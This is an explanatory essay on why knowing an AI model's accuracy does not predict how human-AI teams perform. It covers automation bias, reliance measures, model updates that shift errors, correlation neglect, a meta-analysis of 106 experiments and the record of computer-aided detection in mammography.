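# Predicting human-AI team behaviour: why understanding a model does not make the team predictable

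## What has to be predicted: the model, the person and the team

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that together produce a decision or a piece of work. In hospitals, courts and public offices, the system often provides decision support, which means it gives advice, a score or a warning, and a person makes the final decision. A radiologist may see a mark that software has put on a chest X-ray and either report a tumour or dismiss the mark. A judge may read a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. For several decades, psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied when such teams do better or worse than the person would alone.

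Understanding a model means knowing its rule or inner workings, its accuracy and the kinds of case in which it errs. That knowledge is not enough to predict what a team using the model will do. Suppose a hospital knows exactly what its software will output for every patient next year. To predict the diagnoses, it would also need to know which outputs its doctors will accept, reject or fail to notice, and whether they will reject the right ones. Teams could still be predictable in principle, since this hospital might predict its doctors' decisions rather well if it had watched them work with the software.

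### The predictability problem

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) describe a "predictability problem". They define the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can say what it will do. The definition covers correct outcomes as well as errors. An outcome counts as unpredictable if people could not have foreseen it when the system was deployed, even if it followed logically from how the system works. Taddeo and colleagues give two reasons why people cannot foresee every outcome. Design, development and deployment have so many parts that nobody can account in advance for every source of error. And even a system without such errors may, once in use, produce results that are formally correct but that nobody wanted or foresaw.

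They recommend that governance centre on human-machine teams rather than on AI systems alone. This makes sense wherever an analyst, an officer or a doctor decides whether to act on the system's output, because a certificate for the system then covers only part of what produces the action. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, similarly argues that military command should shift attention from the reliability of models to their fit within human-machine teams.

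Engineers met a version of this problem long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent months watching may be out of practice when the plant needs unusual handling. Laboratory studies of vigilance had also found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log helped little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

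Bainbridge also cited an experiment by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. She warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. An accident to a China Airlines jet followed that pattern. One engine lost power, the autopilot corrected for the loss by lowering a wing, and the crew learned of the trouble when they switched the autopilot off and the aircraft rolled and dived. A complete specification of the autopilot would have described the correction perfectly, but not what the crew would notice.

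### Reliance and its errors

Much of the vocabulary that researchers now apply to AI comes from research on aviation and process control. Reliance is the extent to which a person's final decision follows the AI's output. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called the corresponding faults misuse and disuse of automation, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) treats their classification as foundational. An override is a final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, whether or not the AI was right.

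Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A doctor makes an error of commission by treating a patient for a disease that the software wrongly named, and an error of omission by overlooking a fracture because the software marked nothing on the image. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. According to research reviewed in *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, which tendency people show depends on the task, their earlier experience and what they know of the system's performance.

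Over-reliance is hard to observe. If a doctor and an AI independently reach the same wrong diagnosis, the final decision matches the AI's output, but the AI may not have influenced it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore infer reliance only where the person's first judgement, made before seeing any advice, differs from the advice. Most experimenters now collect that first judgement. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. Nearly all the experiments used lay participants, however, so the measures are better tested on crowd workers than on doctors or judges.

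The labels also depend on hindsight. Someone who knows that an AI is right nine times in ten, and knows nothing else about the case, does best to follow it every time, and will then "over-rely" in one case out of ten. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related objection, that the usual definition of good reliance mixes two separate problems. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right, or may judge that correctly and still choose badly between the AI's answer and their own. Telling people the system's accuracy might fix the first problem but won't necessarily fix the second.

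### Why trust and reliance need separate measurement

Trust is an attitude. Lee and See define it as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes this definition as dominant in the field. Trust calibration is the match between that attitude and how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Reliance is behaviour, and the experiments give several reasons to doubt that a questionnaire about trust can stand in for observing it.

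In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave participants a colour-identification task and an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' use of the aid followed its reliability, but the trust they reported did not differ between the groups. Conversely, in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants who received an explanation of how the aid worked reported more trust in it (5.49 on a seven-point scale, against 5.03 without the explanation) but agreed with it no more often when it was wrong. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more.

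Trust has some predictive value. Among the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, it explained 5.8% of the variance in reliance on the AI's advice, and between 20% and 25% once the analysis separated good advice from bad. The figure rose because dermatologists with more trust switched more readily to correct advice but also held less firmly to a correct first opinion when the advice was wrong. A hospital that learned only that its doctors' trust had risen therefore could not tell whether to expect better diagnoses.

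A single figure for reliance also doesn't show how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. Participants in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* agreed with the aid in 87% of all trials and in 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that team accuracy can vary widely even when the reliance rate and the AI's accuracy are both known. If an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases, team accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The team is always right if people override the AI exactly where it is wrong, and right in one third of cases if they override it only where it is right.

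### A formula for team accuracy

The remedy is to count the cases in which the AI is right apart from those in which it is wrong:

team accuracy = P(AI right) × P(final decision right, given AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(final decision right, given AI wrong)

This identity holds for any team whose decisions we can mark as right or wrong. Testing the model gives P(AI right) and, by subtraction, P(AI wrong). The two conditional terms depend on what people do, so testing the model alone cannot give them.

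Consider an AI that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and three imaginary teams that use it.

| | Right when the AI is right (of 900) | Right when the AI is wrong (of 100) | Right in total (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Team A | 882 (98%) | 20 (20%) | 902 |
| Team B | 765 (85%) | 70 (70%) | 835 |
| Team C | 882 (98%) | 70 (70%) | 952 |

The model is the same in every row, yet the best team gets 117 more cases right than the worst. Team A accepts nearly all of the AI's answers. It corrects 20 of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 18 of its right answers, so it gets two more cases right than the AI alone. Team B catches many more errors but gets far fewer cases right overall, because it also overrules 135 right answers. The AI gives nine right answers for every error, so a training course that raised the share of errors the team corrects by eight percentage points,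 but lowered the share of right answers it keeps by one point, would leave the team slightly worse off.

Complementarity means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. If the people in these teams would have been right in 880 cases without help, Teams A and C both achieve it; at 920, only Team C does. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive a general condition for yes-or-no decisions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always follows an answer on which the two agree, then the team beats both of them if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when the person's view prevails over the AI's.

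Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven sets of clinical data and found complementarity in three. In the other four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who held to their own view against it were wrong more often than right. Their published counts are detailed enough to fill in the formula. In three of the data sets, all with simulated AI advice, the AI was right about 80% of the time:

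| Task | Final decision right when the AI is right | Final decision right when the AI is wrong | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 80% | 66% | 77% |
| Video of ulcerative colitis | 90% | 63% | 84% |
| Capsule video of the small bowel | 90% | 39% | 80% |

The tasks and the clinicians differed, so this is no controlled comparison. It does show how little an accuracy of 80% settles.

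Judging by the counts, the 39% in the last row is due more to clinicians and the AI failing on the same cases than to automation bias. When the AI was wrong about the small bowel, the clinicians' first answer, given before they saw the advice, was right only 46% of the time, compared with 73% in each of the other two tasks. When that first answer was right, they kept it in 85% of cases, more often than the clinicians who judged colitis (78%). Someone who knows where a model errs therefore still needs to know how well people do on those cases.

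### What moves the two conditional terms

Neither term is constant, so an organisation cannot measure it once and keep using the same value. A new version of the model may change both terms as well as P(AI right).

Some of the variation comes from the person. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work in which teams improved when their human members formed an accurate picture of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, although the AI's accuracy stayed the same. Understanding the model matters in such cases, but the user has to understand it, not just the developer.

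The difficulty of the case also matters. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) brings together studies that link harder tasks with stronger over-reliance, which is a problem if the hard cases are also the ones the model gets wrong.

A change to the display can improve people's accuracy on questions the model gets right while barely changing it on questions the model gets wrong. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which the model had low confidence, and some of them saw the model's two leading candidate answers. On questions the model had answered correctly, their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of unassisted people. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A designer who looked only at average accuracy would not see that the display helped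 little where the model most needed correcting.

The workplace determines how much time people have for checking and what training they receive, and both affect reliance. Checking is itself work, as it was for Ephrath's operators, and people in a busy ward or control room may have little time for it.

How people work with a model also changes over time. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 online participants judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Over the trials, participants got better at telling when to rely on a tool whose training data gave the three diseases equal weight. A version with too much dengue in its training data disrupted that learning. Over years, the people themselves change. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and that the plants relied on skills that later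 generations of operators could not be expected to have.

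## How a more accurate model can make a team less accurate

A better model raises P(AI right) in the formula for team accuracy, but the two terms that depend on people can fall far enough to outweigh the gain. Researchers have worked out two ways this can happen. An update may move a model's errors to cases where its users have learned to rely on it. People may also give a stronger model's advice more weight when it only repeats evidence they already have.

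### Learning when a model errs

People who work with an AI for some time form a mental model of when it is right and when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) compares this mental model with the system's true "error boundary", which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. If a hospital's software errs only for older patients with high blood pressure, a doctor who knows this can override it for those patients and accept its advice for everyone else.

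To study how people learn such a boundary, Bansal and colleagues used a game in which players decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer for each object. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button that gives the correct answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing, so accepting makes money on average only where Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. A random rule determines which objects are defective, so players can't become good at spotting defects and can earn well only by learning where Marvin makes mistakes.

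The researchers hired 25 crowd workers for each condition and discarded the results of the worst-performing quarter. On average, the rest came closer to the best possible score as they played more rounds. One worker's log shows how uneven the learning could be. Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After a costly mistake, the worker began to override it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made one more mistake on a small red one, and then began overriding Marvin on all small circles. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

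Some boundaries were easier to learn than others. Workers scored higher when all of Marvin's errors fell on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when they fell on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible features. Workers also did better when Marvin always erred on a certain kind of object than when it only tended to. Outside the game, errors often look irregular to the user, for instance because the software uses information that the user can't see. Two systems with the same accuracy may therefore produce different team results if people can describe one system's errors more easily.

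### Updates that move the errors

When a developer replaces a system, what users have learned about it may stop being true. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied updates that make a system more accurate but conflict with its users' experience.

Suppose, using the payoffs of the assembly-line game, that Marvin gets 200 of every 1,000 objects wrong, all of them small circles, and a player has learned this. She accepts its answer on the other 800, computes the 200 herself, gets every object right and earns $32. An update then cuts Marvin's errors to 100, but these are all large squares. The player keeps accepting the same 800 answers, of which 100 are now wrong. Marvin's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the team's has fallen from 100% to 90%, and her earnings have fallen to $12. She also still computes the 200 small circles, which Marvin would now get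 right. She will earn $36, more than before the update, only once she has learned which objects Marvin now gets wrong.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the imaginary case, that is 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. If the 100 remaining errors had all been small circles, compatibility would have been 100%, and the player would have lost nothing even if she had never noticed the change. A developer can calculate this score from test data without observing users, but the score counts every old success as something users had come to rely on. If users never worked out the old boundary, a low score may matter less.

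Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes an experiment on the same game platform in which team performance fell after an update at cycle 75 contradicted what the players had learned. Ordinary training also tends to produce such incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods did not yield compatible updates in three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a training objective with an added penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. A developer can set the size of the penalty to choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. Microsoft reports that developers can sometimes get a more compatible update without a significant loss of accuracy. Where the loss would be too great, users need an explanation of how the system has changed.

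The game leaves out the player's own expertise, which could weaken the effect in practice. A radiologist may catch some of an updated system's new errors by looking at the image. But the players had unusually good conditions for learning, with a few visible features and feedback after every decision. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a patient had the disease, and in some cases she never finds out. She may therefore understand the old system poorly to begin with, and may take much longer than a player to correct her understanding after an update.

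### Counting the same evidence twice

A better AI can also make a team less accurate on its first day of use, even if the user knows exactly how accurate the AI is. This can happen through correlation neglect, in which the user treats two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source, and so counts the shared part twice.

A doctor has to decide whether a patient has a disease that is as likely to be present as absent. She has a lab report that is right 70% of the time and her own examination, which is right 80% of the time. Given the patient's true condition, the errors in the two are independent. To combine them, she can convert each accuracy into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the source is right. The report has log-odds of ln(70/30), or 0.85, and the examination has ln(80/20), or 1.39. These values add when the report and the examination agree. When they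 conflict, the examination outweighs the report, so the doctor's conclusion always matches the examination and she is right 80% of the time.

Now she receives advice from an AI that reads only the lab report and always agrees with it, so the AI is also right 70% of the time. She would ignore the advice if she understood where it came from, but she takes it for a second opinion and counts the report twice. This gives a total of 1.69 (twice the unrounded 0.847), which exceeds the examination's 1.39. She now sides with the report whenever it conflicts with the examination, and is right only 70% of the time.

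A less accurate AI would have done no harm, because the doctor would still have followed her examination. If the AI misread the report often enough to be right just 57% of the time, its log-odds would be 0.28. The report and the AI together would come to 1.13, less than the examination's 1.39. An AI that is right 95% of the time has log-odds of 2.94, more than the 2.24 of the report and the examination combined, so the doctor follows it even when both contradict it.

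| AI | AI's accuracy | AI's log-odds | What the doctor's decision follows | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Examination | 80% |
| Reads the lab report noisily | 57% | 0.28 | Examination | 80% |
| Reads the lab report exactly | 70% | 0.85 | Lab report | 70% |
| Outweighs both of her sources | 95% | 2.94 | AI | 95% |

As the AI improves, the team's accuracy falls suddenly from 80% to 70%, then rises to 95%. An AI that reads the report with some noise makes no difference to the team until its log-odds pass 0.54, or about 63% accuracy. Beyond that point, the AI and the report together outweigh the examination whenever they agree.

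A hospital could foresee the drop in the third row only if it knew that the doctor reads the same report as the AI and treats the AI's answer as new evidence. Without the AI, she is right in 80% of cases, whether the report is right or wrong. With the AI, she is right in every case where the report is right and in none where it is wrong.

### Complementarity, impairment and automation

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of example into a general model. A person and an AI each try to estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of cues. Every cue equals the true value plus random noise, and each party averages the cues it has. Having more cues makes its estimate more precise, where precision is the reciprocal of the variance of the error. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already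 has. It would be 1 for an AI that reads only the lab report the doctor already has.

In this model, the benefit of AI assistance equals the value of the AI's new information minus the harm from the person's mistakes in using it. The AI's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to the value of its new information. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. An alarm from either one alone leaves the probability of disease at 6.5%. If both raise an alarm and their evidence is independent, the probability is 83.1%. But if the AI repeats the doctor's evidence, two alarms are no more informative than one, and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83.1%.

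A person who used the AI's information perfectly could never do worse for having it. For one who treats all of it as new, Amin and colleagues derive the average squared error:

error with AI = 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

Here p is the precision of what the person knew before seeing any evidence, h is the precision of the person's evidence, and a is the precision of the AI's evidence. Without the AI, the person's error is 1/(p + h). The first term, 1/T, would be the error if the AI's evidence were all new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already knows, is less than half, the AI always helps. If λ is more than half, the AI helps only when a is greater than (2λ − 1)(p + h).

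The formula divides possible teams into three regions: complementarity, impairment (the person does best without the AI) and automation (the AI does best without the person). In one case that Amin and colleagues plot, p and h are both 1 and the person already has 67% of the AI's cues. By their formulas, the person does best alone until the AI's precision reaches 0.68. Complementarity holds from there to about 1.10, and beyond that the AI does best alone. If the overlap were above 75%, this person and AI would have no region of complementarity.

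The harm here is small, however. As the AI's precision rises from zero, the assisted person's error rises to about 2% above the error without the AI, then starts to fall. The doctor lost much more accuracy because she had only two pieces of evidence, so counting one of them twice reversed her decision whenever the two conflicted. The formula shows that a better AI can do harm, but a large loss requires other conditions, such as decisions based on very few cues.

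Improving the AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap between its evidence and the person's. If the AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its evidence that the person already has stays roughly constant. New kinds of data can change that share, and so can a change in what the person looks at. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss. They also show that if some overlap remains and people keep neglecting it, a strong enough AI will do better alone than with a person. That conclusion depends on people never learning to use the AI better.

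### Trust in the model, and a test with crowd workers

These results assume that the person knows how common each outcome is and exactly how precise each source is, and combines everything by the correct formula, yet overlooks the overlap between sources, which is an odd combination. There is evidence that people overlook such overlap. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected correlations between sources, as well as a study of radiologists, discussed in the chest X-ray case below. But people may also discount an AI's advice or give it too much weight, and the results don't account for either.

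The same six researchers relaxed these assumptions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which models yes-or-no decisions and describes a person by two numbers. Awareness is the fraction of the overlap that she takes into account, from zero to one. Trust is the factor by which she multiplies the AI's log-odds, so a trust of 1 gives the advice full weight. If she has no awareness, impairment is possible only if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2. This means she must already have more than half of the AI's evidence if her trust is 1, and more than three quarters if it is one half.

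The doctor would have done better to give the AI half weight. Its reading of the lab report would then have added only 0.42 to the report's 0.85, and she would have followed her examination and been right 80% of the time. With the best AI, however, the same habit would make her less accurate. At half weight its log-odds would be 1.47, so the report and the examination together would outweigh it whenever both disagreed with it. If its errors were independent of theirs, she would be right about 92% of the time instead of 95%. Training doctors to be more sceptical could therefore make them more accurate with one product and less accurate with its successor.

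Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a data set of crowd workers' answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone, then again after seeing a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with assistance. Teams with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below GPT-4o's 88.4% alone, which puts them in the region of automation. Teams with Llama reached 79.5%, against 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference easily explained by chance.

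Trust was 0.285, so the workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would have given it. At that level of trust, the model predicts impairment only when overlap exceeds 86%. Kong and colleagues estimated the actual overlap at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. An alternative method gave 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, which reverses the order but is still far below 86%. The data therefore can't show whether impairment would occur above that threshold.

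The data reject complete correlation neglect, but the degree of awareness remains uncertain. One estimation method gave 0.32 and the other gave 1, which would mean that workers fully accounted for the overlap. Kong and colleagues caution that estimates from this setting may not carry over to medicine or hiring. Their model also fits only loosely. It treats four-option questions as right or wrong, and its formula puts GPT-4o's own accuracy at 84%, about four points too low.

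More trust in the AI would not have helped every team. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for settling disagreements between worker and AI. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question over repeated attempts. It raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points for teams with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points for teams with Llama. The workers may have spotted some of Llama's errors by reading its reasoning, which the rule did not use.

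The gain from assistance was 8.1 percentage points larger with GPT-4o than with Llama. About 93% of that gap came from differences in how often each AI was right when workers' answers were right and when they were wrong. Workers reacted to the two systems in much the same way, so someone who had measured their reactions to one AI and knew where the other erred could have made a good forecast of the gain from the other. But the sample has only about seven answers per worker, which left little time to learn how an AI behaved, and it doesn't test what happens when an update disrupts habits that people have already formed.

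### Average results across 106 experiments

Among the works discussed here, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how often human-AI teams fall short in practice. It combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together.

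On average, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The effect was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. But the teams did considerably better than people alone, with an effect of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74).

The results varied widely, and about 98% of the variation in the first comparison reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular team. The most informative predictor was which partner performed better alone. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when it outperformed people.

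Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tasks from one study that used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in their data set.

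These figures do not prove that better AI makes teams worse. Once the AI is more accurate than the person, the team is compared with the AI instead, so a team can gain accuracy from a better AI and still fall further behind it. Compared with people alone, teams gained more when the AI was the stronger partner (0.74). The figures also compare different experiments rather than following one team through an upgrade. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that teams losing accuracy after their AI improves are an exception, although the average could easily hide such cases.

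The result also depended on the kind of task. Teams scored 0.27 below the better partner when they chose between fixed options, and 0.19 above it when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, as it was based on only 34 effect sizes. On average, neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference, although designers have often relied on both to help people decide when to follow the AI.

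The experiments are limited evidence about current systems because of their age. The period they cover ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and about 85% of the effect sizes come from tasks with a fixed set of options, so few of the experiments can have involved a chatbot that people could question about its answer. AI has since improved at many tasks and may now outperform people at some where people used to do better. The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that teams on those tasks would now be more likely to do worse than the AI alone, but only new experiments can show whether the pattern still holds.

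## Computer-aided detection in mammography and colonoscopy

Breast screening offers a longer record than any laboratory experiment. Radiologists in the United States have been able to use detection software since 1998, and cancer registries show which women they cleared turned out to have cancer. Researchers can therefore compare how the software performed in tests with what happened when radiologists used it to screen hundreds of thousands of women.

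Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) that may be cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits or dense patches. A radiologist then decides whether any of the marked areas needs further examination. The marks are meant to prevent oversights. Most screening images are normal, and a radiologist who has read dozens of them may miss a small abnormality that she would have recognised if she had looked straight at it.

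Screening programmes judge radiologists by how many cancers they find and how many healthy women they alarm. American data collected by Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, give an idea of the numbers. For every 100,000 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD, they recalled about 10,300 women for further tests, and 433 of these women had cancer. Another 76 women had a cancer that the radiologist did not act on and that came to light within a year. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the radiologist acts on, here 433 out of 509, or 85%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist clears, here 90%. A cancer that comes to light after a clear screening and before the next one is an interval cancer. (Machine-learning researchers use "recall" as another word for sensitivity,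 but in screening it means calling a woman back.)

The software's own sensitivity is the share of cancers it marks. Buyers knew that figure from the start, but they could infer little from it about the sensitivity of radiologists who used the software.

### From approval to routine use

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early studies supporting it were done in laboratories and measured how well the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. The programs did well, but nobody had yet shown that radiologists in ordinary clinics would find more cancers with them.

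Other tests did include radiologists. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally been passed as normal, 31 of them from women who later developed an interval cancer. CAD marked the cancer in 16 of these 31 cases, but it also marked something on the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled more of the healthy women, 23.9% instead of 16.9%.

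The value of this trade-off depends on how common cancer is. A quarter of the women in the test had cancer. In a group of 10,000 women, 50 of them with cancer, the same changes in detection and recall rates would mean finding about five more cancers and recalling about 700 more healthy women. Five may be an overestimate, because the test used only cancers that radiologists had previously missed, where an aid can help most.

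Some clinics tried CAD on their own patients by having a radiologist record one reading without CAD's marks and a second after seeing them. Lehman and colleagues cite one such study, of 12,860 patients, among their sources for the most optimistic estimates, a 20% gain in sensitivity. Every cancer the radiologist adds at the second reading counts as a gain from CAD, but this design does not show whether radiologists search less carefully at the first reading when they know the marks are coming.

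Lehman and colleagues calculated that if CAD increased cancer detection by 20%, it would reveal one extra cancer and produce between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for every 1,000 women. To achieve that gain, the radiologist would have to act on the mark for the extra cancer and dismiss the false ones.

In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) to read fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying more for mammograms read with CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

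### What happened in practice

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice in 2007. According to NEJM Clinician, it covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 sites between 1998 and 2002. Seven sites introduced CAD during that time, and their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. This meant that radiologists recalled about 128 of every 1,000 women without cancer, instead of 98. One in 24 recalled women had cancer before CAD, and one in 31 afterwards. Contemporary OB/GYN reported that the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change. Sensitivity rose, but too little to distinguish from chance, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

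These results met with objections. Seven sites is a small sample, and Fenton's team called for larger studies. The radiologists were also new to the software and read film rather than digital images. A year later, Gromet reported more favourable results. He compared radiologists reading alone, alone with CAD, and in pairs. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. But Gromet's comparison with earlier readings was retrospective, and a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, cited by Lehman and colleagues, found significantly more recalls with CAD and no significant improvement in detection.

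Lehman and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with digital images and radiologists who had had longer to get used to CAD. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without. After adjustment for differences among patients and among radiologists, sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. With CAD they found slightly more cancers confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000, against 0.9) but no more invasive ones. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change these results.

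Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The typical radiologist in the group used CAD for 93% of readings, so there were relatively few unaided readings, and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder images. The data make a gain of 20% very hard to believe, though they do not prove that CAD made anyone miss cancers. By then, the United States was spending over $400 million a year on the software.

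Fenton's team found that specificity fell with CAD, while Lehman's found no change. Radiologists may have learned to disregard most of the marks between the two studies. Lehman and colleagues cite a large experiment with digital mammograms, which concluded that CAD marks did not influence radiologists overall. But the images and the software had also changed, so this explanation is still a guess.

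### Missing marks, misplaced marks and skilled readers

As early as 2002, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi at City University London analysed the radiologist and the software as a single system in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, as engineers do with a machine that has a backup. A backup is valuable if it works when the main component fails. By this reasoning, the share of all cancers that CAD marks matters less than the share it marks among those the radiologist would miss. The comparison is imperfect because a radiologist may change how she works when she has a backup, a problem the group went on to study.

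In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 professional film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The readers saw CAD's output and decided whether to recall each woman. The output was wrong for half of the cancers, a far higher proportion than usual. The results were unexpected, so the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without CAD. On average, the readers with CAD had significantly lower sensitivity than those without, and the gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly.

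CAD can fail on a cancer by leaving the image unmarked or by marking the wrong place. An unmarked image may reassure the reader that there is no cancer. A misplaced mark may draw the reader's eye away from the tumour, or may lead her to recall the patient for the wrong reason, which a test that records only the recall decision would count as a success. The study compared different groups of readers, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the readers themselves. It shows that harm should be looked for where CAD fails, but it included an unusual number of these failures, so the overall fall in sensitivity is not an estimate of the fall in a clinic.

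An American experiment reported by Patient Care found the same pattern and put figures on it:

| | Cancers found without CAD | Cancers found with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Cancers that CAD did not mark | 37.4% | 30.1% |

Radiologists already found most of the cancers that CAD marked, so the marks raised their sensitivity on those cancers by only 0.4 percentage points. On the cancers CAD did not mark, their sensitivity fell by 7.3 points. At these rates, CAD would have to mark about 95% of the cancers to keep the radiologists' overall sensitivity unchanged. The exact threshold is uncertain because the 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the gain and the loss explains how a program with a high detection rate could fail to help the radiologists using it.

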